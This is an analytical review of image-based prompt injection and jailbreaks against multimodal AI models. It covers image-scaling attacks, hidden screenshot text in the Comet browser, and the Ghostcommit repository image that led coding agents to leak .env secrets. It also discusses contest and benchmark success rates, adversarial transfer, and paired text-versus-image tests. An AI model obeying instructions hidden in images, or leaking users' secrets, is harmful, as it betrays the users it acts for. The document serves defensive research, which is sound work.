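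This attack depends on the product as much as on the model. Companies shrink images with different methods, and even the same method varies between software libraries, so Trail of Bits had to work out how each product did it by sending in test patterns and studying the distortions. That takes skill, but Trail of Bits released a free program for making such images, so later attackers can skip some of the work. A filter that looks for text in the original upload could miss the attack completely, so it would have to check the shrunken version.

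Trail of Bits doesn't report how many attempts the demonstrations took or how often they failed. It says the weakness extends far beyond the products it names, but doesn't identify the others. The demonstrations are good evidence that the attack works on the named products, but much weaker evidence of how common or reliable it is.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and showing users exactly what the model receives. In Vertex AI Studio, for example, users saw the full-size picture while the model received the smaller one. A preview helps only if someone looks at it, and Trail of Bits considers it more important to prevent text in an image from triggering a sensitive action without the user's explicit approval. The company doesn't mention a reply from Google or a fix.

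### Screenshots in the Comet browser

Two months later, researchers at the browser company Brave described an attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI assistant. Comet lets people take a screenshot of a web page and ask about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib explain that an attacker can hide text on the page by using a colour too close to the background for a person to notice. When the user asks about a screenshot of the page, the assistant reads the hidden text and can follow it as an instruction.

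Anyone who can put content on a page the victim visits could carry out this attack. The victim must take a screenshot, so the attack is less likely to succeed than one that works as soon as the page opens. In another AI browser, Fellou, the researchers found that asking the assistant to go to a page was enough to trigger an attack, but that attack used the page's ordinary text rather than an image.

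The Comet attack is serious because the assistant can act in the browser as the user. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another site's data, under a rule called the same-origin policy. But if the user is logged in to a bank and an email account, the assistant can open both. A sentence on an unrelated page could therefore lead the assistant to open the user's email, and the same-origin policy would not stop it.

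Chaikin and Sahib couldn't determine how Comet reads screenshots, because its code isn't public. They suspect it may use OCR and pass the extracted text to the model with the user's question. If that's right, Comet could at least label the extracted text as untrusted, though the model might still follow instructions in it. If the model reads the screenshot directly, there is no separate text to label.

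Brave makes a competing browser and was planning its own AI features, so it had some commercial interest in publicising a rival's weakness. According to the dates it published, Brave reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and released the details on 21 October. Chaikin and Sahib don't mention a reply from Perplexity or a fix. They recommend keeping AI browsing separate from ordinary browsing, so that an assistant doesn't automatically have access to the user's accounts. They also recommend that the assistant open sites or read email only when the user explicitly asks.

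### An image in a code repository

In July 2026 the ASSET Research Group demonstrated Ghostcommit, an attack on AI coding agents that hides its instruction in a PNG image. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* identifies the researchers as Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the University of Missouri-Kansas City and dates their disclosure to 11 July.

Outsiders often propose changes to software projects through pull requests, which someone reviews before adding them to the code. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes a pull request that adds an ordinary-looking image and a file called AGENTS.md, which gives coding agents the project's rules. The file points to the image, which contains the malicious instruction. A reviewer may miss the instruction by reading the code without opening the image.

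The attack takes effect later, when a developer asks a coding agent to do an unrelated task in the same project. The agent reads the project rules, opens the image and follows the instructions in it. It then looks up the developer's secrets. According to NSFOCUS, these can include the entire contents of the .env file, where programmers commonly keep passwords and access keys. The agent writes the secrets into the code in a disguised form, and if the developer publishes the code, the attacker can recover them.

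The researchers tried the attack in several coding tools, and the result depended more on the tool than on the model. In Cursor and Google's Antigravity, Claude Sonnet followed the instructions in the image and leaked the secrets. In Claude Code, Anthropic's own tool, it read the same rules but refused, saying that leaking secrets would be inappropriate. Every other model the researchers tested in Claude Code also refused.

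This is the clearest evidence so far that the product around a model can determine whether an image attack works. A coding tool controls which files to load, which project rules to treat as trustworthy and what the model is told about security. Malwarebytes concludes that the tool and its permissions make the attack possible, rather than the model alone. That goes a little far, because in Claude Code the model still detected the problem. The tool may have protected the user by giving the model better instructions, and a stronger attack might get past those.

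Malwarebytes doesn't say which version of Sonnet the researchers used or how many times they ran each combination. If they ran each one only once or twice, some of the difference could be due to chance, though the consistent refusals in Claude Code make that less likely. Malwarebytes also doesn't mention any response from the makers of Cursor or Antigravity.

### How the tools affect the harm

The harm from an injection depends largely on what the assistant can do. Trail of Bits's images worked in both the Gemini web app and Gemini CLI, but the calendar theft took place in the CLI, where the model was connected to Zapier and didn't need permission to use it.

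Asking the user to confirm sensitive actions would probably have stopped that theft, because someone who uploads a picture and is then asked to approve an email to a stranger has a good chance of noticing. However, confirmation adds steps to a process people use agents to simplify, and someone who sees dozens of requests a day may start approving them without reading.

Asking for approval would also do less against Ghostcommit, because the developer has asked the agent to write code and a request to approve the edit would look normal. The developer would have to spot the disguised secrets among the other changes. Keeping passwords where the agent can't read them is a better defence, because the agent can't leak a password it never sees. Malwarebytes recommends restricting access to secrets for this reason.

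The medical studies are an exception to the idea that more tools mean more harm. Those models couldn't send an email or change a file, but a doctor who believed a false report could leave a cancer untreated. Restricting the model's permissions wouldn't help, because the doctor is the one who acts, so Clusmann and colleagues recommend that humans check critical decisions. The check has to include the original scan, since a doctor who reads only the model's description can't see what it left out.

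### Have criminals used these attacks?

All of the cases above are demonstrations by researchers or curious users. Trail of Bits, Chaikin and Sahib, Clusmann and colleagues, and Malwarebytes describe no confirmed case of a criminal using an image this way. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) is a study of hidden messages to AI on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but it covers text, not images.

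Such a crime may have happened without being detected, because a successful attack may leave very little for the victim to notice. In the Gemini CLI demonstration, the picture looked normal, and in Ghostcommit, the agent could complete its assigned task while copying the secrets. A company that later discovered a password had been stolen might never connect the theft to a picture.

Criminals may also have had little reason to use images, since ordinary text can carry an injection without the attacker having to work out how a product resizes images. Images become more attractive to attackers when text filters improve or when the target product works mainly from screenshots.

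## How often do image attacks succeed in large tests?

Two large public tests counted failures as well as successes, which one-off demonstrations do not. Gray Swan offered prizes to people who attacked six models by hand, and researchers in Italy sent thousands of ready-made attacks to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### A competition with prizes

Gray Swan (2025) invited people to use images to jailbreak leading AI models in its Visual Vulnerabilities Challenge, which ran from 19 March to 20 April 2025. Every attack had to include at least one image, according to the contest page, *Visual Vulnerabilities*. New goals came out each week, such as making a model guess a stranger's job from a portrait or give the exact address of a building in a photo.

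In *Picture Perfect Jailbreaks*, Gray Swan's own account of the contest, Croft reports 193,309 conversational turns, 41,233 submissions and 14,448 confirmed jailbreaks. That is a success rate of 7.5% per turn, or about 35% per submission. The rate per turn ranged from 5.2% for the most resistant model to 9.4% for the least resistant. Croft doesn't name the models, so readers can't match either figure to a product or check what has replaced it. Any commercial model from that spring is now several generations old.

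Counting by turns understates how often players reached their goals, because a conversation that takes ten turns to get a forbidden answer counts as nine failures and one success. Jay Rana, the contest's champion, told Croft that long conversations were a common weakness across the models. He says he reached every goal with a single role-play script, changing a few details each time and using pictures in place of harmful words.

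Other players also reused a few scripts with new pictures, so the 14,448 jailbreaks came from far fewer methods. Blocking the most popular scripts might have prevented a large share of the jailbreaks.

An AI system and human reviewers judged the submissions on three points: whether the attack relied on the image, how harmful the answer was, and how original the attack was. Without the first criterion, a player could have submitted an ordinary text jailbreak with a random photo attached. The originality score should have discouraged copying, but the reused scripts suggest that changing the picture was often enough to get around it. Croft doesn't report how many decisions the human reviewers made or how often they disagreed with the AI.

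Reviewers spent more time judging optical illusions than any other category. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and even the strongest models confidently got such pictures wrong. The reviewers had to decide whether a wrong measurement was a safety failure or just a mistake about geometry. It hardly seems like a jailbreak, since no developer forbids a model to misjudge a line's length. Croft doesn't say how many of these cases the reviewers accepted.

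The players chose to enter, and some were very experienced. Rana, for example, had already come eighth in a Microsoft contest on prompt injection. The $60,000 in prizes also gave players a reason to keep trying after a refusal. These factors push the success rate above what ordinary users would achieve, although the contest also attracted beginners, who probably lowered it. Gray Swan bars players from using automated tools and from sharing jailbreaks before it awards the prizes, but a real attacker could ignore both rules.

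Prizes also affect which attacks people try. Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* describes a separate contest on AI agents in which the ten players with the most breaks got fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute, and the first 50 newcomers to score a break got $100 each. Rewarding the number of breaks encourages players to repeat a working script, preferably on an easy model. If the visual contest also rewarded the number of breaks, the gap between 5.2% and 9.4% may partly reflect where the best players spent their time.

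A low success rate doesn't always mean a model has good safeguards, either. One judge was surprised by how long players took to get an address from a photo, since models are very good at working out where a picture was taken. He thought the stronger models were withholding addresses, while the weaker ones needed a lot of guidance to find them.

### The same attacks on every model

Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026), in *PHANTOM*, avoided the problems of prizes and self-selection by preparing the attacks in advance. PHANTOM, which came out in June 2026, is a public collection of 47,524 attacks, each combining a picture with text. The researchers took about 7,000 harmful requests from four earlier test sets and added 747 about child safety, which they wrote with help from GPT-5.4. They then turned the requests into attacks using six open models and five published methods:

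- BAP combines computed pixel changes with a reworded request.
- IDEATOR uses one AI model to write the text and another to generate a related picture, and revises both over a short conversation.
- MML disguises the request as text in an image, which the target model has to restore.
- FC Attack presents the request as a flowchart.
- CSDJ splits the request into parts and puts them in separate pictures among unrelated ones.

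The researchers chose methods that worked well in a small trial without taking too much computing time. PHANTOM's results therefore show how models respond to effective attacks, rather than to a typical sample of what people try.

For the main test, the team selected 1,100 attacks per method, 20 for each of 55 types of harm, and sent the same attacks to every model through the APIs. The attack success rate is the share of these attacks that the judge counted as successful. The team did not adjust attacks after a refusal, whereas Gray Swan's players could.

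| Method | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAP | 16% | 49% | 8% | 44% | 39% | 38% |
| IDEATOR | 30% | 38% | 9% | 33% | 26% | 53% |
| MML | 76%* | 85% | 56%* | 3% | 15% | 43%* |
| FC Attack | 61% | 71% | 71% | 63% | 67% | 37% |
| CSDJ | 79% | 83% | 78% | 75% | 78% | 66% |

The three results marked with an asterisk seem to come from a different set of attacks. One category should contain 80 attacks per method, so every rate in it should be a multiple of 1.25%. The published MML rate for GPT-5.4 in that category is 71.76%, which fits 61 successes out of 85. The three models are the oldest in the table from each company, so the team may have tested them in an earlier round. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer flagship models.

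These rates are far higher than the developers' own results suggest. In OpenAI's image test, GPT-5.5 answered 98.6% of requests about extremism safely, while PHANTOM's five methods got harmful content from it between 38% and 85% of the time. The topics and judges differ, but the gap is probably mainly due to PHANTOM's attacks disguising the request. OpenAI's test mostly measures whether a model recognises an undisguised forbidden request.

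The three methods that put the request into the image as text (MML, FC Attack and CSDJ) generally succeeded most often. CSDJ worked at least 66% of the time on every commercial model, but only 6% of the time on LLaVA-1.6, an older open model, perhaps because that model couldn't combine the pieces. This fits NVIDIA's argument that better visual reasoning makes picture puzzles a more practical attack, though MML's disguised text worked on LLaVA-1.6 75% of the time.

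MML's success rate fell from 56% on Claude Opus 4.6 to 3% on Opus 4.7, while BAP's rose from 8% to 44%. The change of sample could explain some of the fall in MML but hardly all of it. These shifts don't show in the average across the five methods, which is between 43% and 45% for Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8. An attacker can choose the method that works best, so the highest figure in each column is more useful than the average for judging how safe a model is.

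#### Empty answers and an automated judge

Sometimes a model's API returned an empty answer. Gallivanone and colleagues called these "hard refusals" and counted them as failed attacks, which is reasonable for measuring whether the attacker got anything harmful. However, the researchers think a content filter probably caused most of them. The Claude models returned far more empty answers than the others, and the GPT models the fewest, so some of Claude's apparent advantage may come from the filter rather than the model. A few empty answers might also be technical faults.

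The team judged all the answers with Abel-24-HarmClassifier, a public program that decides whether an answer is harmful, and didn't check them by hand. They note that recent models rarely comply fully with a harmful request and more often give a long answer with some harmful content. Long, helpful answers contain more text that the classifier could flag, even when the model is trying to avoid harm. The researchers therefore ask readers to treat the figures as comparisons between models under this classifier, not as absolute measures of harm.

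Success rates also depend on which requests are tested. PHANTOM's largest category covers medical, legal and financial advice as well as manipulation, and a commercial assistant may be allowed to answer some of those requests. The results also don't include the same requests typed as plain text, so it's unclear how many the models would have answered without an attack. This is less of a concern for cybercrime, where CSDJ succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

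### Do images made on open models work on commercial ones?

PHANTOM developed all its attacks on open models, and many also worked on commercial ones. This isn't surprising for text in a picture, because any model that reads well can read the same words. The disputed case is a picture whose pixels a program has adjusted to mislead a particular open model. If the picture also works on a model the program had no access to, researchers call this "transfer". BAP adjusts pixels but also rewords the typed request, so its results can't show which change made the attacks work.

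An early test found that attack pictures computed on an open model did not transfer to GPT-4V, the model behind ChatGPT. *Red Teaming GPT-4V* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models with 1,445 harmful questions. Two of the attacks used pictures computed on the open model MiniGPT-4, where they succeeded 34% and 37% of the time, according to an automated judge. Neither succeeded on GPT-4V, and FigStep's written requests succeeded 0.07% of the time, or about once. But the computed pictures accompanied a typed harmful question, so GPT-4V could refuse based on the text alone.

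In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) searched much more thoroughly, using more than 40 open models, for a single picture that would make a model answer many different forbidden requests. They had Claude 3 Opus judge whether the answers were both harmful and useful. Every picture worked on the model it was made for, and the team made one that worked on eight models at once. The pictures had little or no effect on models they weren't made for.

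The exceptions were almost identical models. The team made a picture on one model and tried it on three others built from the same parts, with some extra training data. The harmfulness score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the original model. Pictures transferred much better when the team made them using eight models closely related to the target. Outsiders have no such models for ChatGPT, and further training of even the same model made a picture much less effective.

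Schaeffer and colleagues write that they largely failed to achieve transfer despite serious efforts, but they don't claim it is impossible. They didn't try any commercial models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) notes that another team independently got the same negative result in 2024, and proposes an explanation.

#### Why a picture might not transfer

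Two models can give identical answers while representing information differently. Gupta and colleagues show this with a simple model that turns an input x into a list of numbers φ(x), multiplies each number by a weight from a list w, and adds the results to get the output w·φ(x). A second model could rotate both φ(x) and the weights in the same way and give the same output for every input.

If an attacker changes the input x, both models are affected equally. If the attacker instead adds a change δ directly to the internal numbers, the first model's output changes by w·δ and the second's by w·Qδ, where Q is the rotation. These changes are usually very different. If the rotation is random and there are H internal numbers, the attack that works best on the first model has, on average, about √(2/(πH)) times as much effect on the second, which is about 1% for 4,096 numbers. That effect is as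 likely to push the output away from what the attacker intends as towards it.

The researchers argue that pictures are more like the second kind of attack. All language models take in words, but each vision-language model converts a picture into its own internal vectors, so a picture adjusted for one model may have little effect on another. In their experiments, text jailbreaks did transfer between open vision-language models, though the success rate on new models ranged from 0% to 100%.

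Real models, however, often learn from similar data, and some share the same image encoder, so they aren't random rotations of each other. Gupta and colleagues found that image attacks could transfer between two models whose internal representations were similar enough. Outsiders don't know how similar the commercial models are to open ones, so the theory can't rule out transfer to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

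#### Transfer with an easier goal

In *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, which first appeared in March 2026, Ding, Xia and colleagues claim to have achieved prompt injection against commercial models with pictures made using open image encoders. Each picture was meant to make the model produce a sentence the attackers had chosen. In one task, the model had to caption a photo, and the attackers wanted it to recommend a web search instead. In the other, it had to answer a question about a picture, and they wanted a particular wrong answer. They used 100 pictures for each task.

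| Model, since replaced | Captions: attacks judged successful | Questions: attacks judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81% | 79% |
| Claude 4.5 | 7% | 2% |

A larger run with 1,000 pictures, without Claude, gave 65% for GPT-4o, 54% for GPT-5 and 73% for Gemini 2.5.

The test for success was fairly lenient. Another AI model scored how closely each answer matched the intended sentence, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success. GPT-4o's captions averaged 0.339 over all 100 pictures, so the successful ones can't have averaged more than about 0.46, and many probably expressed only part of the intended message. The results for questions are more convincing. The attack succeeded 82% of the time and GPT-4o's average score was 0.82, so nearly every success was a close match.

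Ding and colleagues' pictures also contained the intended sentence in faint letters, so some of the attacks may have succeeded because the models read it. When the researchers left the letters out, the success rate on GPT-4o's captions fell from 74% to 54%. The computed changes therefore did transfer, but they don't account for all of the 74%.

This is compatible with what Schaeffer and colleagues found, because their goal was much harder. They needed a picture that would overcome a model's safety training across many different requests. Ding and colleagues only needed theirs to produce one harmless sentence, which developers have no reason to train a model to refuse. They also counted a somewhat similar sentence as a success, while Schaeffer and colleagues looked for answers that would actually help someone do harm.

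The easier goal is still a realistic threat, since a wrong answer alone can do harm, as with the cancer scans. Claude 4.5's low attack success rates show that commercial models aren't all equally vulnerable, but the researchers don't establish why Claude did better.

Papers have claimed transfer for jailbreaks as well as injection. *Defense-to-Attack* (2025) reports that jailbreaks using pictures computed on open models succeeded 36% to 57% of the time on a Gemini model, compared with 1% to 5% for a simpler attack. The full title of *One Attack to Fool Them All* (September 2026) also claims "highly transferable" attacks on frontier models. A convincing test for jailbreaks would send a commercial model the same typed text twice, once with the computed picture and once with the original, and compare the answers. If both versions worked equally well, the text would be responsible for the jailbreak.

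## Does a request in an image succeed more often than the same request in text?

PHANTOM's high success rates don't show whether a request succeeds more often in an image than in text, because the test didn't include the same requests typed plainly. People often call images the weak point of AI chatbots, usually arguing that developers do most of their safety training on text, so a model may answer a request in a picture that it would refuse in writing.

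Answering this question requires a paired test, in which researchers send a model the same forbidden request as text and as an image, then compare the answers. The model, the judge and the number of tries must be the same for both versions, since extra tries with the image would be enough to make it look more dangerous.

The image and text versions should also disguise the request in the same way. Many image attacks turn the request into a puzzle, and the same puzzle might work just as well in text. If researchers compare a picture puzzle with a plainly typed request, they can't tell whether the picture or the puzzle caused any difference in success rate.

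### The same disguise in words and in pictures

*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, from May 2026, comes close to this design. The researchers took 159 forbidden requests from a public collection called HarmBench, disguised them in four ways, and made text versions for comparison:

- In the cipher, symbols stand for words and a key explains them. The text version uses nonsense words instead of symbols.
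- In object replacement, a harmless object takes the place of a dangerous one in a photo, and the model has to work out what belongs there.
- In word replacement, the same thing happens to a word on a book cover or poster. Both kinds of replacement share one text version, which swaps a word in ordinary sentences.
- In the riddles, the model has to solve analogies, either drawn or written, to find the missing words of the request.

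Three AI models classified each answer as a refusal, a misunderstanding, partial compliance or compliance. A misunderstanding is an incoherent or off-topic answer, and partial compliance is an attempt without much useful detail. For most attacks, the tested model answered each request five times, and the attack succeeded if at least one answer fully complied. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded, first as text and then as images.

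| Model | Cipher | Object replacement | Word replacement | Riddles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7% / 40.9% | 8.1% / 4.1% | 8.1% / 12.9% | 39.6% / 13.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% / 8.2% | 16.9% / 11.5% | 16.9% / 14.4% | 24.5% / 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% / 97.5% | 58.8% / 52.0% | 58.8% / 32.8% | 67.9% / 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1% / 14.5% | 19.0% / 45.6% | 19.0% / 48.6% | — / 6.3% |
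| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8% / 86.2% | 29.5% / 35.6% | 29.5% / 51.5% | 51.6% / 29.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9% / 87.4% | 39.0% / 41.1% | 39.0% / 58.1% | 62.3% / 38.4% |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since. The two Qwen models are open models from Alibaba.

The image version succeeded more often in 11 of the 23 comparisons, so images had no general advantage. Riddles worked better as text on every model that had results for both versions. Word replacement worked much better in images on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Qwen models, but much worse on Gemini 3 Flash. Some gaps are too small to matter, such as the difference of one request out of 159 between the two versions of the cipher on Qwen3-VL-235B.

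Claude Haiku 4.5 has the largest gap in favour of pictures, with the cipher succeeding on 17 requests as text and 65 as pictures. The riddles succeeded on 63 as text and 22 as pictures, a gap in favour of text just smaller than Gemini 3 Flash's on word replacement, which is the largest. Neither of Claude Haiku 4.5's differences is likely to be chance. The replacement results are much less certain. For word replacement, the published percentages fit 12 successes in 148 requests as text and 18 in 139 as pictures, a difference that could easily be chance.

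The word replacement result for Haiku also depends on the number of tries. With one try, the text version succeeded more often, at 6.1% against 3.6% for the image version. With five tries, the image version succeeded more often, because its rate more than tripled while the text version's rose by only 2 points. Two other comparisons in the study also reverse between one try and five.

The scoring has two further problems. In an appendix on word replacement, the researchers count partial compliance as success, although they don't in the main text, so the picture results for that attack may be slightly inflated. For the riddles, they tried every combination of up to three candidate riddles per missing word, or up to 81 for a request with four missing words. They did this for both text and picture riddles, so those results are comparable with each other but not with the other attacks.

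### Refusing a request and failing to understand it

A model that misreads an image can look safe, as in OpenAI's image test, but the four outcomes distinguish misreading from a real refusal. The next table covers all attempts rather than the best of five and leaves out the small share of partial compliance. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Model and attack | Refused | Misunderstood | Complied | Complied, leaving out misunderstandings |
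|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, cipher in text | 95.2% | 0.6% | 3.9% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, cipher in pictures | 45.8% | 37.2% | 13.5% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, riddles in text | 37.9% | 37.1% | 22.2% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, riddles in pictures | 25.8% | 67.8% | 5.4% | 17% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, riddles in text | 27.1% | 38.1% | 33.8% | 55% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, riddles in pictures | 12.4% | 70.4% | 16.7% | 56% |

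Qwen3-VL-235B complied with half as many picture riddles as text riddles, mainly because it misunderstood 70% of the picture riddles. It refused picture riddles less often than text riddles, and when it understood a riddle, it complied about as often whether the riddle was a picture or text. If Alibaba improved the model's vision without changing its safety training, the attack success rate on picture riddles could rise from 17% towards 56%, assuming the model would treat the riddles it now misunderstands like those it already understands.

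Claude Haiku 4.5 misunderstood more than a third of the picture ciphers but still complied with them more than three times as often as with the text versions, so it is probably more vulnerable to picture ciphers than the attack's success rate indicates. Haiku complied less often with picture riddles than with text riddles, and misunderstanding explains only part of that gap. Even among the riddles it understood, it complied half as often with pictures as with text. Perhaps the most obviously dangerous ideas are also the easiest to draw, so the picture riddles Haiku could solve were the ones it was most likely to refuse.

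Better vision doesn't necessarily make a model less safe. The picture cipher succeeded on 14.5% of requests with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97.5% with Gemini 3 Flash, although Pro is the larger model and presumably reads pictures at least as well. A model that can't read a request can't comply with it, so better vision removes an accidental protection. Whether the attack then succeeds depends on whether the model refuses the requests it can now read.

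All three judges agreed in 84.3% of 3,975 cases. More than a third of their disagreements were about whether to score a response as misunderstanding or compliance, while 3.8% were about whether to score it as refusal or compliance. When there was no majority, the researchers used the lowest score, so they may have recorded some compliance as misunderstanding. Two of the judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also among the models tested.

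Similarly, testing only with tiny or blurred text can make a model look safer than it is. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, sent four models 1,000 jailbreaks, both as typed text and as pictures of text in a range of sizes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 1.2% of the pictures at the smallest text size and 21.6% at the most effective size. Heavy blurring reduced its rate to 0.7%.

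An attack in an image can also fail when the model reads it correctly. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested prompt injection by planting instructions in documents and giving the documents to models either as text or as pictures of the pages. Models often copied out a planted instruction correctly and identified it as an instruction, but didn't follow it. On 46 documents, Qwen3-VL-8B answered the user's question perfectly in both forms. For these documents, it followed an instruction to add a marker to its answer 72.4% of the time in text and 3.4% in pictures. General illegibility can't explain this gap, because the model read enough of the pictured pages to answer the questions.

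Models followed more of the instructions on the same pages when the user gave permission to follow instructions in the document. This is good evidence that they could read many of the instructions they had previously ignored.

### Does adding any picture help?

The mere presence of an image might weaken a model's safeguards. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, tested this in October 2026 with 313 forbidden requests and five main models. They sent each request as plain text, then with an unrelated harmless photo, and finally in several kinds of attack image.

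The attacks came from four families. Three of them, FigStep, MML and CSDJ, were also used in earlier tests. The fourth, VisCo, uses a picture to create a misleading context for the request. Each number below is the share of requests that succeeded in a single try.

| Model | Typed request | With a harmless photo | FigStep | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 0% | 0% | 83% (MML) |
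| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.6% | 0% | 1% | 32% (CSDJ) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3% | 0% | 13% | 90% (MML) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.7% | 4.8% | 29% | 96% (MML) |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 8.6% | 10.9% | 73% | 84% (CSDJ) |

Adding the harmless photo made almost no difference. GLM's small increase amounts to about seven requests. Attack images greatly raised the success rate on most models, so an image's content matters much more than whether an image is present.

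However, most of these attacks also disguise the request, and the team didn't test the same disguises in typed form. FigStep, which comes closest to a plain picture of the request, did no better than typing on GPT-4o and barely better on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but much better on the three open models. Even closely related models can differ. In the May study, FigStep succeeded on 33% of requests in one try with Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 1% for Sonnet 4.5 in this study, although the two studies used different requests and judges.

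#### A mistake that looked like a discovery

Chen and colleagues also found a serious flaw in their own earlier experiments. CSDJ is based on the theory that a picture with many parts distracts a model from recognising a harmful request. To test this, Chen's team compared pictures made of one, four and twelve tiles. On Gemma, the success rate was 46 percentage points higher with twelve tiles than with one, which seemed to confirm the theory.

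But the software filled in the tiles in order, with the text of the request last. The pictures with one and four tiles, where Gemma had seemed to resist the request, contained none of that text. The picture with twelve tiles contained all of it.

In the corrected test, every picture had twelve tiles and the full request, and only the number of different background pictures varied. Requests succeeded against Gemma 46.0% of the time with one background picture and 45.4% with nine. Against Qwen, the rate rose from 18.5% to 22.0%, which could be chance. The variety of background pictures therefore had no detectable effect. The team didn't repeat the original comparison with the text visible throughout, so it is still unknown whether the number of tiles matters.

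Another of their experiments shows how filters can distort a comparison. When the team filled the background with random noise, the attack never succeeded on Claude, but the provider's system had intercepted all 313 requests, so the result doesn't show how Claude itself would have responded. The system intercepted 41.5% of requests when the background was a scene related to the request, and 4.2% when it was an unrelated photo. Differences between those success rates would therefore mostly reflect how the filter reacted to each background.

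The team could attribute a change in success rate to a single measured property of the image in only one case. On Qwen3-VL-8B, replacing background scenes related to the request with scenes made for other requests lowered the success rate by about 12 points. The other models showed no clear effect. A difference in padding and borders, which the team hadn't set out to study, coincided with a 19-point gap on Gemma. An unchecked layout difference can therefore make a paired test misleading.

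### Plain requests in seven languages

Derner and Batistič (2025) provide the best evidence that images can be a weak point. In *Beyond Words*, they sent harmful requests both as typed text and as images of black text on a white background, with no other disguise. They translated the requests into six other languages and tested three models on 14 June 2025: GPT-4.1 mini (the snapshot of 14 April 2025), Llama 4 Scout and Qwen2-VL-72B. All three developers have since released newer models.

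In 19 of the 21 combinations of model and language, a larger share of requests succeeded as pictures than as text. The increase was usually small in English. On GPT-4.1 mini, the success rate rose from 1% to 5%, while on Llama 4 Scout, typed requests succeeded more often than pictures, at 11% against 4%. The increases were much larger in languages with less training data. GPT-4.1 mini's rate rose from 1% to 32% in Valencian, the variety of Catalan spoken around Valencia, and from 2% to 21% in Slovenian.

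GPT-4.1 mini refused 83% of the Valencian requests when they were typed and 51% when they were in a picture. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the drop, because the share of answers that were neither refusals nor harmful stayed at about one in six. Poor translation can't be the whole explanation either, since the typed and pictured requests used the same translations.

The judging is a greater concern. GPT-4o decided whether each answer was "harmful or inappropriate", a looser standard than whether the answer would help someone do harm. Because the pictures came without a typed question, a model might have translated or repeated the offensive text instead of answering it, and GPT-4o could have counted that as harmful. Derner and Batistič checked some of the judgements by hand and found them generally accurate, but they didn't report how many they checked or how often they disagreed.

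Adding an instruction to ignore all safeguards never raised the success rate of attacks with pictures on GPT-4.1 mini, and usually lowered it. In Valencian, the rate fell from 32% to 21%. The instruction may have made the attacks easier for the model to detect.

### Are images the weak point?

Requests in images succeed more often for some models and attacks, but Balakrishnan and colleagues found the opposite on two well-known commercial models. On GPT-4o, typed jailbreaks succeeded 35.6% of the time, compared with 7.7% for images at the most effective text size. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 46.6% and 21.6%. Text had a smaller advantage on Mistral Large 3 (85.0% against 75.5%) and almost none on a small Qwen model. The team had turned off the guardrails on the service that hosted the commercial models, so those filters can't explain the difference.

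Different starting prompts probably explain much of the disagreement with Derner and Batistič. Their typed requests were plain, and GPT-4.1 mini answered only 1% of them, so using images could hardly lower the success rate. Balakrishnan and colleagues began with jailbreaks that people or programs had written to work as text, so the success rate had plenty of room to fall. Some of those jailbreaks contain strings of characters that a program computed to disrupt a model, and turning them into images reduced their success on GPT-4o from 76.4% to 4.9%. Ordinary written jailbreaks also became much less effective as images, with their success on Claude falling from 42.8% to 21.0%.

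Prompt injection also worked less often through pictures than through text. Liu and colleagues tested three kinds of planted instruction on six models, and in all 18 comparisons the model followed the instruction less often when it was in a picture. GPT-5-nano followed 78% of text instructions to add a marker to its answer and none of those in pictures. Claude Haiku 5.5 followed few in text and none in pictures. Results for pictures still varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite followed 47% of the marker instructions in pictures, and Qwen3-VL-8B followed 78% of the instructions in pictures to replace its whole answer.

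That protection weakened when the attacker could try up to eight versions of an instruction. The gap between text and pictures then largely disappeared on Qwen and Gemini for two of the three kinds, though not on GPT-5-nano. A company that turned documents into pictures as a defence would get less protection against a persistent attacker than a single-try test suggests.

Measurements inside one open model give some support to the idea that safety training works less well on pictures. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* measured a pattern of activity in Qwen3-VL-32B that accompanies refusals. The pattern was strongest for openly harmful text and weaker for openly harmful pictures. It was weaker still, in both text and pictures, when harmless words or objects replaced the harmful ones. In this model, disguising a request seems to matter more than putting it in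 a picture.

An attacker can also use whichever form works better on a particular model. On GPT-5.2, the most successful of the four disguises was the text riddle, at 24.5%, while no picture version exceeded 14.4%. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, word replacement in pictures reached 48.6%, against 19.0% for the best published text result. The data company Appen found that the gap between image and text shifted between model generations, so developers need to test both forms again with each release.

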